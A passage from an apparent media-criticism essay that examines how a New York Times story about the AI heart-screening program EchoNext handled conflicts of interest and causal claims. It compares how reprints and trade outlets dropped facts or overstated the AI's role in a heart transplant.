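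Kolata evidently knew about the OpenEvidence arrangement before the announcement, since she had interviewed Zack about it. Companies commonly brief science reporters before a launch, and journals send them papers under embargo, meaning that the reporters agree not to publish before a set time. Authors usually learn their publication date in advance, so Pathway Labs could have planned its announcement around the article without help from the journal or the newspaper. There is no evidence that *Nature Medicine* or the Times chose June 22 to suit the company.

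In her sixth paragraph, well before she quotes Elias, Kolata discloses the most important interest, which is that he had started a company to market the program. Zack's job title also makes his interest fairly clear, although she doesn't explain how either company would earn money from a free service.

She doesn't mention the funding round, perhaps because she didn't know about it. The more serious omission is the hospital's investment. Her article presents NewYork-Presbyterian as the place where the research happened and where the patient was lucky to turn up. Readers would see the hospital differently if they knew it was investing in the company. The hospital disclosed this only in the last sentence of its announcement. Pathway Labs' release lists the lead investors, AlleyCorp and Breyer Capital, but not the hospital.

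At least one more author may have had ties to the company. The FDA record lists Jeffrey Ruhl as the applicant's correspondent, and the article's 17 authors include a J. A. Ruhl, presumably the same person.

Mehran is independent of the authors and works at Mount Sinai, a different hospital system. However, she leads the American College of Cardiology, which has agreed to supply OpenEvidence with its medical guidance and planned a joint expert group, an online resource center and a podcast series with the company (American College of Cardiology, 2025). The announcement doesn't mention EchoNext, and the partnership doesn't show that Mehran has a personal stake in either company. Her remark about the quiet office also does little to promote the program. Still, Kolata quoted both Mehran and an OpenEvidence executive, so the partnership would have been worth mentioning.

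### How the story changed as it spread

The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted Kolata's article almost word for word, including Mehran's concession and the mention of Elias's company. The Connecticut Hospital Association circulated the full text in its daily news clips. Human Progress, a website that collects evidence that the world is improving, printed only the first six paragraphs, so its readers learned about the abnormal ECG and the company but not that a cardiologist would have ordered the scan.

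Rewritten versions of the story left out more. HLTH's *Pathway Labs Raises $8.5M and Launches FDA-Approved EchoNext AI* (2026) combined the case with the funding news and omitted the asthma diagnosis and the discharge. In that version, the ECG doesn't lead to a definite diagnosis, researchers flag it, and more tests follow, so the doctors appear to have made no mistake. HLTH also quotes Elias on the cost of scanning everyone but doesn't mention that he founded Pathway Labs.

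TechTarget omits both abnormal heart results. It describes the laboratory tests as normal and doesn't mention that the ECG was abnormal. It also reports that the doctors told the patient he had an asthma "flare-up", which implies that he already had asthma. None of the fuller accounts mentions existing asthma, which would make the discharge look more reasonable.

Advisory Board kept Mehran's concession but left out any mention of Elias's company. Kolata had described the patient's heart as beating "feebly". Advisory Board changed this to "slowly", which is wrong because the heart had been beating fast. Its headline also changed "most likely saved" to "life-saving".

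The hosts of Code & Cure went further. Hagopian said that AI had "literally saved someone's life". But she had also read the journal article, so listeners heard about the tobacco use and the improvement after treatment, neither of which is in Kolata's story. Her co-host raised the problem of false alarms but admitted he couldn't remember the rate.

The table compares these accounts with the hospital's longer article and two pieces from the day of the launch.

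| Account | Abnormal ECG | Raised marker | Discharge | Elias's company | Hospital's investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolata | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| NewYork-Presbyterian, longer article | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pathway Labs | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shryock | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| HLTH | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| TechTarget | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advisory Board | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
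| Code & Cure | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

No account contains all five facts. A reader would need both Kolata's article and the hospital's longer one to learn that two heart tests were abnormal and that the hospital had invested in the program that caught the mistake.

Other accounts also overstated the AI's role in the transplant. In the passage TechTarget quotes from the journal article, the patient is the first with "AI-detected advanced heart failure leading to heart transplantation". In this wording, the heart failure led to the transplant, which is true. Pathway Labs called it "the world's first heart transplant due to AI detection of disease", which makes the detection the cause. Shryock changed "due to" to "attributable to" but made clear that this was the company's description. Columbia DBMI credited EchoNext's "early detection" with leading to a life-saving transplant, although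 the patient's ejection fraction of 10 percent was a sign of very advanced disease.

The stronger version appeared in the journal article before the company used it. The article's title refers to "artificial intelligence-enhanced diagnostics leading to heart transplantation", which makes the diagnosis sound like the cause. In NewYork-Presbyterian's video, Elias similarly credits another of his team's programs with the first mitral valve replacement "due to AI".

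Research on press releases suggests that such wording matters. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 releases from 20 British universities with the underlying studies and 668 news stories. A third of the releases made a stronger causal claim than the study did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it didn't. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, and it didn't include company press releases. The researchers also found little evidence that exaggerated releases attracted more coverage.

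Kolata's article came out before the company's release, so the release doesn't explain her opening sentence unless she saw a draft. The release better explains the trade coverage, although Shryock attributed the claim to the company and so repeated it without endorsing it.

The hospital also used the newspaper story to raise money. NewYork-Presbyterian's *New York Times Features Cardiac AI Program Developed at NYP* links to Kolata's article and says philanthropy makes this kind of progress possible. The page describes the patterns EchoNext finds as "difficult to identify" by ordinary review, which is more careful than Kolata's phrase. But it doesn't mention Pathway Labs or the hospital's stake in it, which a donor might want to know.

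In a passage quoted by Futurism, *Nature Medicine*'s April editorial had called for clearer expectations about how the clinical impact of medical AI is "communicated".

### Would a doctor in the newsroom have helped?

Prasad wants newspapers to have in-house medical expertise or stop covering medicine. A commenter under his post wanted a doctor to screen the Times's work.

Some of the Times's medical writers have been doctors. Lawrence Altman, a physician, joined the paper as a reporter in 1969 and covered medicine for decades. Lisa Sanders, an internist at Yale, has long written the Diagnosis column in the Times's magazine about puzzling cases like this one. Kolata studied molecular biology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and has a master's degree in applied mathematics, but she is not a doctor. The Times has not said whether anyone with medical training read her article before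 it ran.

Prasad is right that a doctor reporting the case might well have asked about the blood tests, which would have given the raised marker a better chance of getting into the story. But the journal article had 17 authors, several of them doctors, and neither they nor the journal made sure that it named the marker, so medical training doesn't guarantee that someone will ask the obvious question, particularly about a success story.

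Kolata also got the expertise she needed on the most important point from Mehran, but she put Mehran's answer in the eleventh paragraph, after an opening that credited AI with saving the man's life. An editor with no medical training could have noticed that the opening didn't fit with Mehran's answer and asked how often the program is wrong. "Disservice" is a fair word for the opening sentence and the missing blood test, but it is too harsh for the article as a whole, which gave careful readers much of what they needed to reach Prasad's main conclusion themselves.
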